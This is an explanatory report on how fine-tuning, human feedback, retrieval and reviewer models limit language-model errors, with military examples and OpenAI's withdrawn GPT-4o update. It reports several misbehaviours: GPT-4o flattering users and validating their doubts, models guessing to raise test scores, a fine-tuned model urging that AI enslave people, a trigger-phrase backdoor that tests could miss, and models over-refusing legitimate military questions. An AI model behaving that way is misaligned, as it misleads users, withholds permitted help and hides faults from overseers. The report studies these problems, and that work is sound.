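# Fine-tuning, human feedback, retrieval and reviewer models as combined controls on language-model outputs

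## The four controls and the errors they address

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each token that might come next, picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. These probabilities are determined by numbers called weights, which developers first set by training the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining.

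Developers limit what a language model writes in four main ways. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it to produce answers that people would judge favourably. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages in the model's input, so that the model answers from them. A reviewer model, which is either a second model or a second run of the same one, checks an answer for faults before anyone uses it. The model that writes the answer is called the generator.

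Nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a statement is true. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares language models to improvisers, who are good at continuing a pattern but have no built-in way to verify the result. "Take 50 milligrams" and "take 500 milligrams" have the same grammar and professional tone. The training text contains millions of examples of that tone for a model to learn from, but perhaps only one example of the right number, or none, so the sentence is fluent whether or not the number is correct. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination; here the term also covers a false claim that a source supports a statement.

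### Why models guess

One might expect cleaner training text to solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that it would not. The authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, assume training text with no errors in it at all and compare two tasks: writing valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They show that writing is at least as hard, because any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. If the sorter makes mistakes, the writer must too. In symbols,

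error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score by simply rescaling its probabilities.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern links a name to a date. For a person whose birthday the training text never mentions, sorting true dates from false is close to a coin toss, so the lower bound on the writing error approaches 100%. Kalai and colleagues also estimate that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning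 goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would a program that looked up a fixed list of facts and declined everything else. The proof's bound doesn't apply to either because they no longer reproduce the distribution of their training text. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer when it lacks knowledge or evidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not done so reliably because of how models are scored. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten widely used tests that they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining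 and one gave partial credit.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. This half of the argument, which concerns incentives, is weaker than the mathematics because the count of ten tests shows that scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing results from developers pursuing those scores.

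### How often current models guess

Models differ so widely in how often they guess that guessing cannot be a fixed property of the technology. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, and its current version has 3,000 open-answer questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or not attempted. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

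That was the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026); GPT-6.2 Sol stood at 55%. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. New releases do not always guess less often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate on an older set of questions from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, but the next Astra model guessed more often than its predecessor.

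A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which implies that about 12 in every 100 of its responses are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high setting, answers only 58% correctly, but it gives a wrong answer to fewer than 5 questions in 100 because it mostly abstains on the rest. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The test also covers only a narrow part of the problem, because models give short factual answers from what they learned in training, without documents to consult or a reviewer to check the result.

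### Where each control acts

Fine-tuning and human feedback both change the generator's weights before users ask it questions. In fine-tuning, developers supply examples for the generator to imitate. In RLHF, they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. The reward model then scores new answers, and training shifts the generator towards answers that score highly. Both methods affect all later answers, and the knowledge in the weights starts to go out of date when training stops.

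Retrieval changes the model's input at the time of use without changing its weights. A developer who wants the system to reflect a new rule replaces a document. The aim is to produce grounded answers, which are answers that the supplied text supports. A reviewer model acts on the finished output, so it is the only one of the four controls that can respond to a particular mistake after the generator has made it. Ji and colleagues describe a similar but simpler control, the toxicity filter, which is a separate model that screens answers for abusive text before the user sees them.

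Developers can also intervene earlier by removing unwanted material from the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues explain why many are reluctant to rely on this filtering. In one experiment, it made the model less likely to produce harmful text but also worsened its results on standard tests. They consider the later controls imperfect too, and note that developers often use several together.

### Five errors in an answer about a drug dose

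A language model's answer can be wrong in several ways, and a control that prevents one kind of error may not prevent another. In an invented example, a nurse asks a hospital's question-answering system how much of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, to give a patient who weighs 70 kilograms and has badly damaged kidneys. The drug's current label sets a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram twice a day for most adults, but once a day for people with poor kidney function, whose bodies clear the drug slowly. The label also carries a warning about bleeding in people who take certain painkillers, one of which this patient takes. A good answer would give the dose as 70 milligrams once a day, include the warning, and leave the decision to the prescribing doctor.

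| Error | What goes wrong | In the dose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The generator states a falsehood that comes from no source | 40 milligrams three times a day |
| Statement the source does not support | The answer cites a text that does not contain the claim | 90 milligrams once a day, with the label as the reference |
| Grounded statement that is wrong or does not apply | The text supports the claim, but the text is mistaken, outdated or about a different situation | 70 milligrams twice a day, correctly taken from the rule for most adults |
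| Omission | Everything in the answer is true, but something the user needs is missing | 70 milligrams once a day, with no mention of the painkiller |
| Harmful or unauthorised advice | The answer recommends something dangerous, or something the system has no authority to decide | An instruction to start the drug at once, without the doctor |

Only the errors in the first two rows are hallucinations. An answer without hallucinations can still injure the patient, and a model with a perfect score on AA-Omniscience could still make any of the errors in the last three rows.

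Suppose the hospital's developers begin by fine-tuning the generator on several thousand answers by pharmacists. The generator becomes more reliable on doses that recur in those answers and learns to mention kidney function, so it should invent fewer facts about common drugs and make fewer routine omissions. For a drug that appears once or never, it may now guess a dose in a pharmacist's style, which makes the guess harder to spot. Kalai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications* (2025), a tutorial based on work in financial services, recommends fine-tuning mainly for behaviour, such as tone, format and adherence to internal procedures, rather than for facts that change.

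Human feedback applies most directly to the last row. If raters comparing answers consistently prefer those that leave prescribing to the doctor, the generator will tend to write such answers. Raters can reward abstention in the same way. But a rater who does not know the drug has no basis for preferring the right dose when one answer says "70 milligrams once a day" and the other says "70 milligrams twice a day", and both are well written. The reward model then learns nothing about the dose from that comparison, and may learn to favour whichever answer sounds more certain.

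Retrieval puts the label in the generator's input. This makes an invented dose less likely, lets a revised label take effect as soon as someone loads it, and gives the nurse a reference to check. But the generator may not receive every relevant part of the label, because search systems usually cut documents into short pieces. The tutorial recommends pieces of 500 to 1,000 characters and has the system pass on the five most similar to the question, provided they have a similarity score of at least 0.7. If one piece contains the rule for most adults and the exception for damaged kidneys is in another that ranks sixth, the generator receives an accurate passage and writes a grounded answer that doubles this patient's daily dose. The generator can also misreport a passage it did receive, which is how the 90 milligrams could arise.

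The reviewer model gets the question, the retrieved passages and the draft. Comparing the draft with the label should catch the 90 milligrams, and a rule against bypassing the doctor should catch the instruction to start at once. The double dose is harder to catch because the draft agrees with the passage. The reviewer needs to find the kidney exception in its own search or know it from training, and then connect it with the patient. Omissions are even harder to catch because the draft contains no false sentence to check, so the reviewer needs an independent list of what a complete answer includes. A reviewer built on the same model as the generator may also lack the same facts. Errors that two models share more often than chance would predict are called correlated errors, and the reviewer misses those it shares with the generator.

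If the nurse did not mention the kidneys and the patient's record contains no recent blood test, the missing result cannot come from training, searching or reviewing. The system can ask for it, abstain, or escalate the case to a human for a decision.

### What makes a deployment high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes if a single wrong output can cause serious harm, such as an injury, the loss of a legal right or a wrong military decision. How often errors occur does not affect the definition. A system that is wrong once in a thousand answers may be excellent for drafting advertisements but unacceptable for setting doses. Serious harm can also be financial. According to the tutorial, one incorrect statement about a fee or a regulation in financial services can lead to a regulatory violation or a lawsuit.

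Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, if a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(k+1). The threshold is 50% when the harm equals the good, and 99% when a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. Below the threshold, the system should abstain or escalate. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties matched to real harms are impractical for general tests, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. A hospital or bank that deploys a system for one purpose can estimate the harm more easily.

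The tutorial argues for combining controls by analogy with computer security, where people don't rely on a firewall alone to protect a network and, likewise, shouldn't rely on one technique to stop hallucinations. It combines careful prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning, but not RLHF, in a system that searches the company's documents, answers if the best passages are similar enough to the question, and otherwise refers the customer to a person. The required similarity rises with the risk, from 0.75 for general policy questions to between 0.85 and 0.90 for regulatory ones.

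The analogy holds to the extent that the layers fail on different answers. Two checks that each miss one bad answer in ten together let through one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten if they miss the same ones. A similarity threshold can let through passages that do not apply, because it measures only how closely they resemble the question. In the dose case, the rule for most adults could pass even the strictest threshold.

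## Domain fine-tuning in military language models

General language models often handle military vocabulary badly. In October 2022, analysts at The Research and Analysis Center (TRAC), part of US Army Futures Command, used a small open model called T0 to summarise documents from a large Army experiment. T0 handled much of the material adequately but did worse on text full of jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. TRAC later fine-tuned three successive models, called TRACLM, on the Army's own publications. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how each model was built and tested, including what went wrong.

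### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Fine-tuning repeats the procedure of pretraining on different text. The training software gives the model a passage and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually comes next. It expresses the mismatch as a number called the loss. For a passage of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all N tokens)

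where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose an Army manual explains that PIR stands for "priority intelligence requirement". If the model gives "priority" a probability of 5% at that point, the token adds 3.0 to the total before averaging. At 50% it would add only 0.7, and at 100% nothing.

The software then calculates how a small increase in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

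new weight = old weight − η × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each training step. It has to be small because each weight contributes to answers on many subjects, and a large step can damage abilities unrelated to the Army. EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs on one open model. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learning rate of one millionth or lower worked best.

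Developers apply this procedure to two kinds of text. In continued pretraining, they use raw documents, such as manuals, and the model learns to continue them. In supervised fine-tuning, they use requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to respond to requests. They usually compute the loss only on the answer. In both cases, the loss falls when the model reproduces the training text, even if that text is wrong or states a superseded rule.

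### Three versions of TRACLM

TRAC downloaded 4,329 unclassified documents from the Army's publications website, including regulations, field manuals, technical manuals and 2,901 general orders. The documents contained about 82 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions developers use to train even a small model from scratch, but TRAC expected them to be enough to adapt a model already trained on English.

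For TRACLM-v1, TRAC used continued pretraining alone. It converted the text to lower case, tidied the spacing and trained RedPajama-INCITE, an open model with 3 billion weights, on it for one pass. Training took 18 hours, but the loss levelled off within the first quarter of the run. The model could continue an Army document but could not reliably follow instructions.

TRAC built TRACLM-v2 on the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. It removed tables of contents, references and acknowledgements from the documents, since they contain little to learn, and added a second stage of supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 questions and answers. The resulting chatbot was usable but handled follow-up questions poorly. Ruiz and Sell suspected that the question set was too small and, more importantly, that none of it concerned the Army.

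For TRACLM-v3, TRAC therefore turned the manuals into questions and answers. Mixtral, a larger open model, generated a question-and-answer pair from each piece of text in each of several categories, then evaluated the result. It had up to ten attempts to reach a quality threshold, and TRAC discarded text that never produced an acceptable pair. TRAC mixed the resulting 500,000 or so pairs with about 300,000 general ones and trained Mistral 7B on them in a single 26-hour stage. The weakness of this method is that Mixtral evaluated its own pairs, so any misreading of a manual that it failed to detect became training data.

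### What MilBench measured

TRAC had judged its first two models by reading their answers to a standard set of prompts. It then built a test called MilBench to measure performance numerically. One part contains 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at the US Military Academy and the Army's staff college. The other four parts have 10,000 items each, drawn from military text. They test whether a model can choose a missing word, tell whether one sentence follows another, tell whether a sentence paraphrases a paragraph, and tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. MilBench also includes general tests, such as MMLU, to detect any loss of ordinary knowledge.

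| Model (scores in %) | Army exam questions | Missing word | Next sentence | Paraphrase | Same meaning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v1 | 31.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 | 67.1 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| TRACLM-v2 | 57.7 | 51.2 | 65.3 | 39.9 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| TRACLM-v3 | 69.9 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 61.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.8 | 66.2 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 73.7 | 52.0 |
| Mixtral | 70.3 | 76.6 | 57.9 | 43.8 | 73.9 | 68.1 |
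| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

TRACLM-v3 has the highest average of the models that Ruiz and Sell compared, 69.2 with the general tests included, against 66.0 for the much larger Mixtral. Much of its advantage comes from the next-sentence task, where familiarity with how Army documents are written helps. On the exam questions, which are closer to what a soldier might ask, the general-purpose Llama 3 scored three points higher than TRACLM-v3. With only 577 questions, that gap could be due to chance, but the scores don't suggest that fine-tuning put the Army's model ahead on them.

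The improvement from one TRACLM version to the next is also hard to interpret, because each started from a newer base model. A fairer comparison is with Mistral 7B Instruct, which shares TRACLM-v3's base but had no special training on Army manuals. TRACLM-v3 beats it by nine points on the exam questions, but also by nine points on MMLU, which suggests that some of the gain comes from better general instruction training and not from doctrine.

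MilBench can't measure hallucination. It takes the model's five most probable next tokens, discards any that are not valid answers and scores the most probable one left, so the model can't invent an answer. When conversing with TRACLM-v3, Ruiz and Sell noticed that it hallucinated more as the text approached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. It also generated confident claims that OpenAI had created it, because some of the 300,000 general training examples contained that claim. They advise researchers to verify everything the model produces.

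EdgeRunner AI instead tested written answers, which a second model graded. It fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million records derived from military documents and websites, then compared it with GPT-5 on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. By the company's own figures, its model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. Some of the ties are doubtful. On the combat-medic test at the medium setting, the tuned model made 32% more errors than GPT-5, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it counted as a tie. GPT-5 clearly won that test at the high setting. Average parity is less reassuring if the model is weaker in battlefield medicine. The tuned model largely kept its general abilities, with one significant loss in eighteen comparisons, on school mathematics at the lowest setting.

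### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning may be a poor way to add facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment on new information that Kalai and colleagues cite. The researchers questioned PaLM 2, a Google model, repeatedly to find out which facts it could already recall and how reliably. They then fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets of short questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

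The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could have answered from its existing knowledge, and these errors increased in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because at that point the model had fitted mainly the familiar examples. Plausibly, each unknown example trains the model to guess, by training it to give an answer that nothing in its weights supports.

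In Gekhman's experiment, hallucination increased as the model learned the new material. This is a concern for anyone using fine-tuning to teach a model doctrine, because the model learns more of the new material with each pass through the data. TRAC used three passes for TRACLM-v3, and FitzGerald and colleagues recommend five to ten. However, the experiment used short factual questions and a single model that is now old, and long manuals may have a different effect.

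### Defense Llama and the removal of refusals

Fine-tuning can also change which questions a model will answer. In November 2024, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and AI systems, announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for cleared military and intelligence staff. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, the company used supervised fine-tuning on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies that match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict. It then used human feedback to set the model's tone, with examples based on the intelligence community's style guides.

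Dan Tadross, who led the work, said that ordinary models refused many legitimate questions about warfare even on secure networks. He said that an officer in an exercise will slam the laptop closed if a model tells them to seek a diplomatic solution. In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, a commercial model declined to discuss which munition would destroy a hardened structure near a civilian facility, while Defense Llama listed factors to consider, such as the distance to civilians. Defense Llama also described Iran's tactics against coalition forces, which the commercial model refused to do. Scale ran the demonstration itself, and it did not establish whether Defense Llama's answers were good.

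The Intercept (2024) showed weapons specialists an image from Scale's marketing in which Defense Llama answered a question about bombing a concrete building. One specialist found that the answer gave the wrong warhead designation and referred to a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States does not have. He added that such advice is "worthless" without more information about the building. Scale replied that the image was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions. A model that refuses such a question, for whatever reason, does not make these errors. Developers who train away refusals lose this accidental protection unless they teach the model to abstain when it lacks knowledge.

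Making a model refuse less may also lower its accuracy. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, report that EdgeRunner's tuned model still refused 97% of 221 legitimate questions written by Army veterans, and that a version altered to answer 93% of them scored 14% lower on average across the company's military tests.

Scale trains its model on humanitarian law. This training might be expected to replace blanket refusals by teaching the model which uses of force are lawful, but ordinary models already recognise many of these rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and their average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. Treatment of detainees and moral reasoning were among the weakest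 categories. In a typical question, the model has to pick out the rule on proportionality from three options, two of them plainly wrong. A planner who asks about a target supplies no such list, so the model would have to raise the risk to civilians unprompted, which the test doesn't measure.

### Effects outside the training domain

Fine-tuning a model to change one behaviour can unintentionally change others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of eight questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security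 class. In another version, the bad behaviour appeared only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so a test without the phrase would have missed it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues got similar results by training models far smaller than TRACLM on bad medical advice.

None of this work involved military models, and training a model to answer an officer's lawful questions is very different from training it to hide flaws in someone's code. The security-class result also suggests that a legitimate context protects the model from wider changes in behavior. Still, a developer who has trained a model on targeting questions cannot assume that its behavior on medical or personnel questions is unchanged.

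Good behaviour can spread beyond the training examples too, though less dependably. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct fell to almost nothing on a test that used quite different, fictional dilemmas. When the researchers trained directly on cases resembling the test, the test score improved but results on separate audits did not. But Jack Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often alter it only in narrow contexts. It is therefore hard to predict how widely the effects of training will extend, and a military developer who sees a high score on questions like the training examples has only weak evidence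 of how the model will behave on other questions.

### Army and Pentagon models in 2026

The Pentagon has meanwhile brought large commercial models onto its networks. On 1 May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. Five days later Scale AI's Pentagon contract grew fivefold to $500 million (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*). On 31 August a version of ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, for work with sensitive but unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*).

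Small tuned models are still useful when the network fails or an enemy destroys the data centre, which is EdgeRunner's main argument for them. The U.S. Army wants both developers and soldiers to be able to fine-tune models in its new command-and-control system, according to its *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

The Army's own chatbot project, VICTOR, relies more on documents and is meant to answer soldiers' questions from doctrine and other units' recorded lessons. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) announced in August that a first group of soldiers and civilians was testing it and that the Army aimed to launch it to the force in the autumn. Later that month, an Army official described it as a prototype and said that the Army was starting to load more than 1,600 databases and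 that the release would start in October, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026).

Press accounts such as Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) describe these records as training data, but officials stress a retrieval feature. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said VICTOR can cite the lessons learned by different units, and IBTimes UK reported that the citations are meant to reduce errors. Citations do little to address a concern mentioned in Semafor's report, that a chatbot inclined to agree with its user could be dangerous in combat.

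Army doctrine changes, which is a reason to retrieve it from documents rather than train it into a model's weights. The Army issued a new edition of FM 3-0, its manual on operations, in March 2025. TRAC last collected documents in April 2024, so the newest edition TRACLM-v3 can have learned is the one from 2022. To correct the model, TRAC would have to train it again, and the new text might not displace the old.

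### Checking answers against the manuals

In the AFCEA opinion article *Building a Specialized GPT*, Army programme manager Brandon Stackpole recommends fine-tuning on classified data, followed by feedback from cleared analysts, with retrieval as the safeguard against hallucination. He writes that the model "isn't allowed to answer from memory", but this is an instruction that the model may fail to follow. Primer, a company that sells AI software to defence and intelligence agencies, found that retrieval systems using leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, still made errors in 5% to 10% of cases. Bohannon gives an example in *A foundation for trustworthy AI in Army intelligence and operations*. A retrieved report contained a Russian allegation that British special forces had helped a Ukrainian operation, but the generated answer had the Ukrainians helping the British.

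Primer's remedy, RAG-V, adds a reviewer model. It splits the answer into separate factual claims and checks each one in its own query, which contains the user's question, the full answer, the claim and the cited sources. The model returns yes or no with an explanation. If a claim fails, the system rewrites only the sentence that contains it and checks the whole answer again. One rewrite fixes most errors, and the most Primer had seen was six. RAG-V even flagged a true statement, that the FSB is Russia's security service, because the generator had supplied it from memory and the source didn't mention it. Bohannon defends this strictness, arguing that a guess about military jargon could easily be wrong.

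Primer says RAG-V reduces the error rate from about 10% to 0.1%, but Bohannon does not describe the test behind this figure. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs no more than once in a thousand answers, a tester would need about 3,000 consecutive correct answers, judged independently of the reviewer model. The figure also counts only departures from the sources as errors, so if the collection still contains the 2022 edition of FM 3-0, an answer that accurately repeats a withdrawn rule passes.

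HemingwAI, a system from the contractor ASRC Federal, flags possible errors and leaves a person to correct them. Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe in *HemingwAI* how it breaks an answer into simple claims, searches a reference collection for evidence on each, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A small model separately rates the answer for relevance, subjectivity and completeness, so the system also looks for omissions. In a live demonstration with Army manuals, the generator expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI highlighted the mistake and linked to the paragraph with the correct term.

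The company tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 answers that people have labelled as hallucinated or not. It reports that HemingwAI was 11% to 21% better at telling the two apart than Llama 3.2, a small general model, working alone. The company drew only 100 answers for each run, and it loaded HaluBench's reference passages into HemingwAI but does not mention giving them to Llama. Some of the gain may therefore come from having the passages rather than from the checking method. The company's own specialists also ran the trial with Army manuals.

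HemingwAI reports a confidence score, which is the share of claims it could verify. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 22 scores 81.8%. The score gives every claim the same weight, so an answer with 21 correct background claims and one wrong grid reference for a strike scores 95%. Safety then depends on whether the officer reads the highlighted line.

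## Human feedback and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Scale AI fine-tuned Defense Llama on military texts and then used human feedback to set its tone. Feedback suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. Most people can pick the better of two chatbot answers, though few could write a good answer to every question. RLHF turns many such choices into a score and trains the generator to raise it. In April 2025 OpenAI changed what went into that score for GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

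### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater says which is better. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It is typically a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

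P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. The loss for each comparison is −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher and 2.13 if it scores that answer two points lower. The software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself and is not the probability that the answer is correct.

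In the last stage the generator answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater reads these answers. The software tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln[p_new(y|x) / p_start(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, p_new the probability that the generator now gives to that answer, and p_start the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as before and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points. Its average, leaving out β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Without the penalty, the generator could drift into strange text that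 happens to score well.

If training found the exact maximum, each answer's new probability would be its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%. Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. With a β of 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other answer becomes about 2.7 times what it was before training.

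Developers now use many variants of RLHF. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes methods that skip the separate reward model or replace the raters with an AI judge, but still calls RLHF dominant for aligning models with human preferences. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that models trained only on such checkable tasks did poorly at everyday chat, and the researchers returned to a preference-based reward model for chat.

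### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT was the first large demonstration of RLHF on general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, which makes it an efficient way to collect comparisons. The final stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

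The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT added outside information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of this improvement may come from the demonstrations, since GPT-3 was trained on neither demonstrations nor raters' preferences. Raters can also catch made-up information on these tasks by checking the input, which they can't do when a model gives a drug dose from memory.

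The contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time, so it had learned roughly as much as their disagreements allowed. Under their instructions, the raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT still made up facts and sometimes went along with a false premise in the user's request.

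### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the facts don't support it. On Sunday the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

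OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

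In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI had given a simpler reason, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights of the signals or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. That data is a plausible cause of the flattery, but OpenAI has not shown how much it contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who chat with each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about tone and style, and they did not name sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time,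 but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were good. The experts' unease was the only warning that did not depend on this user feedback.

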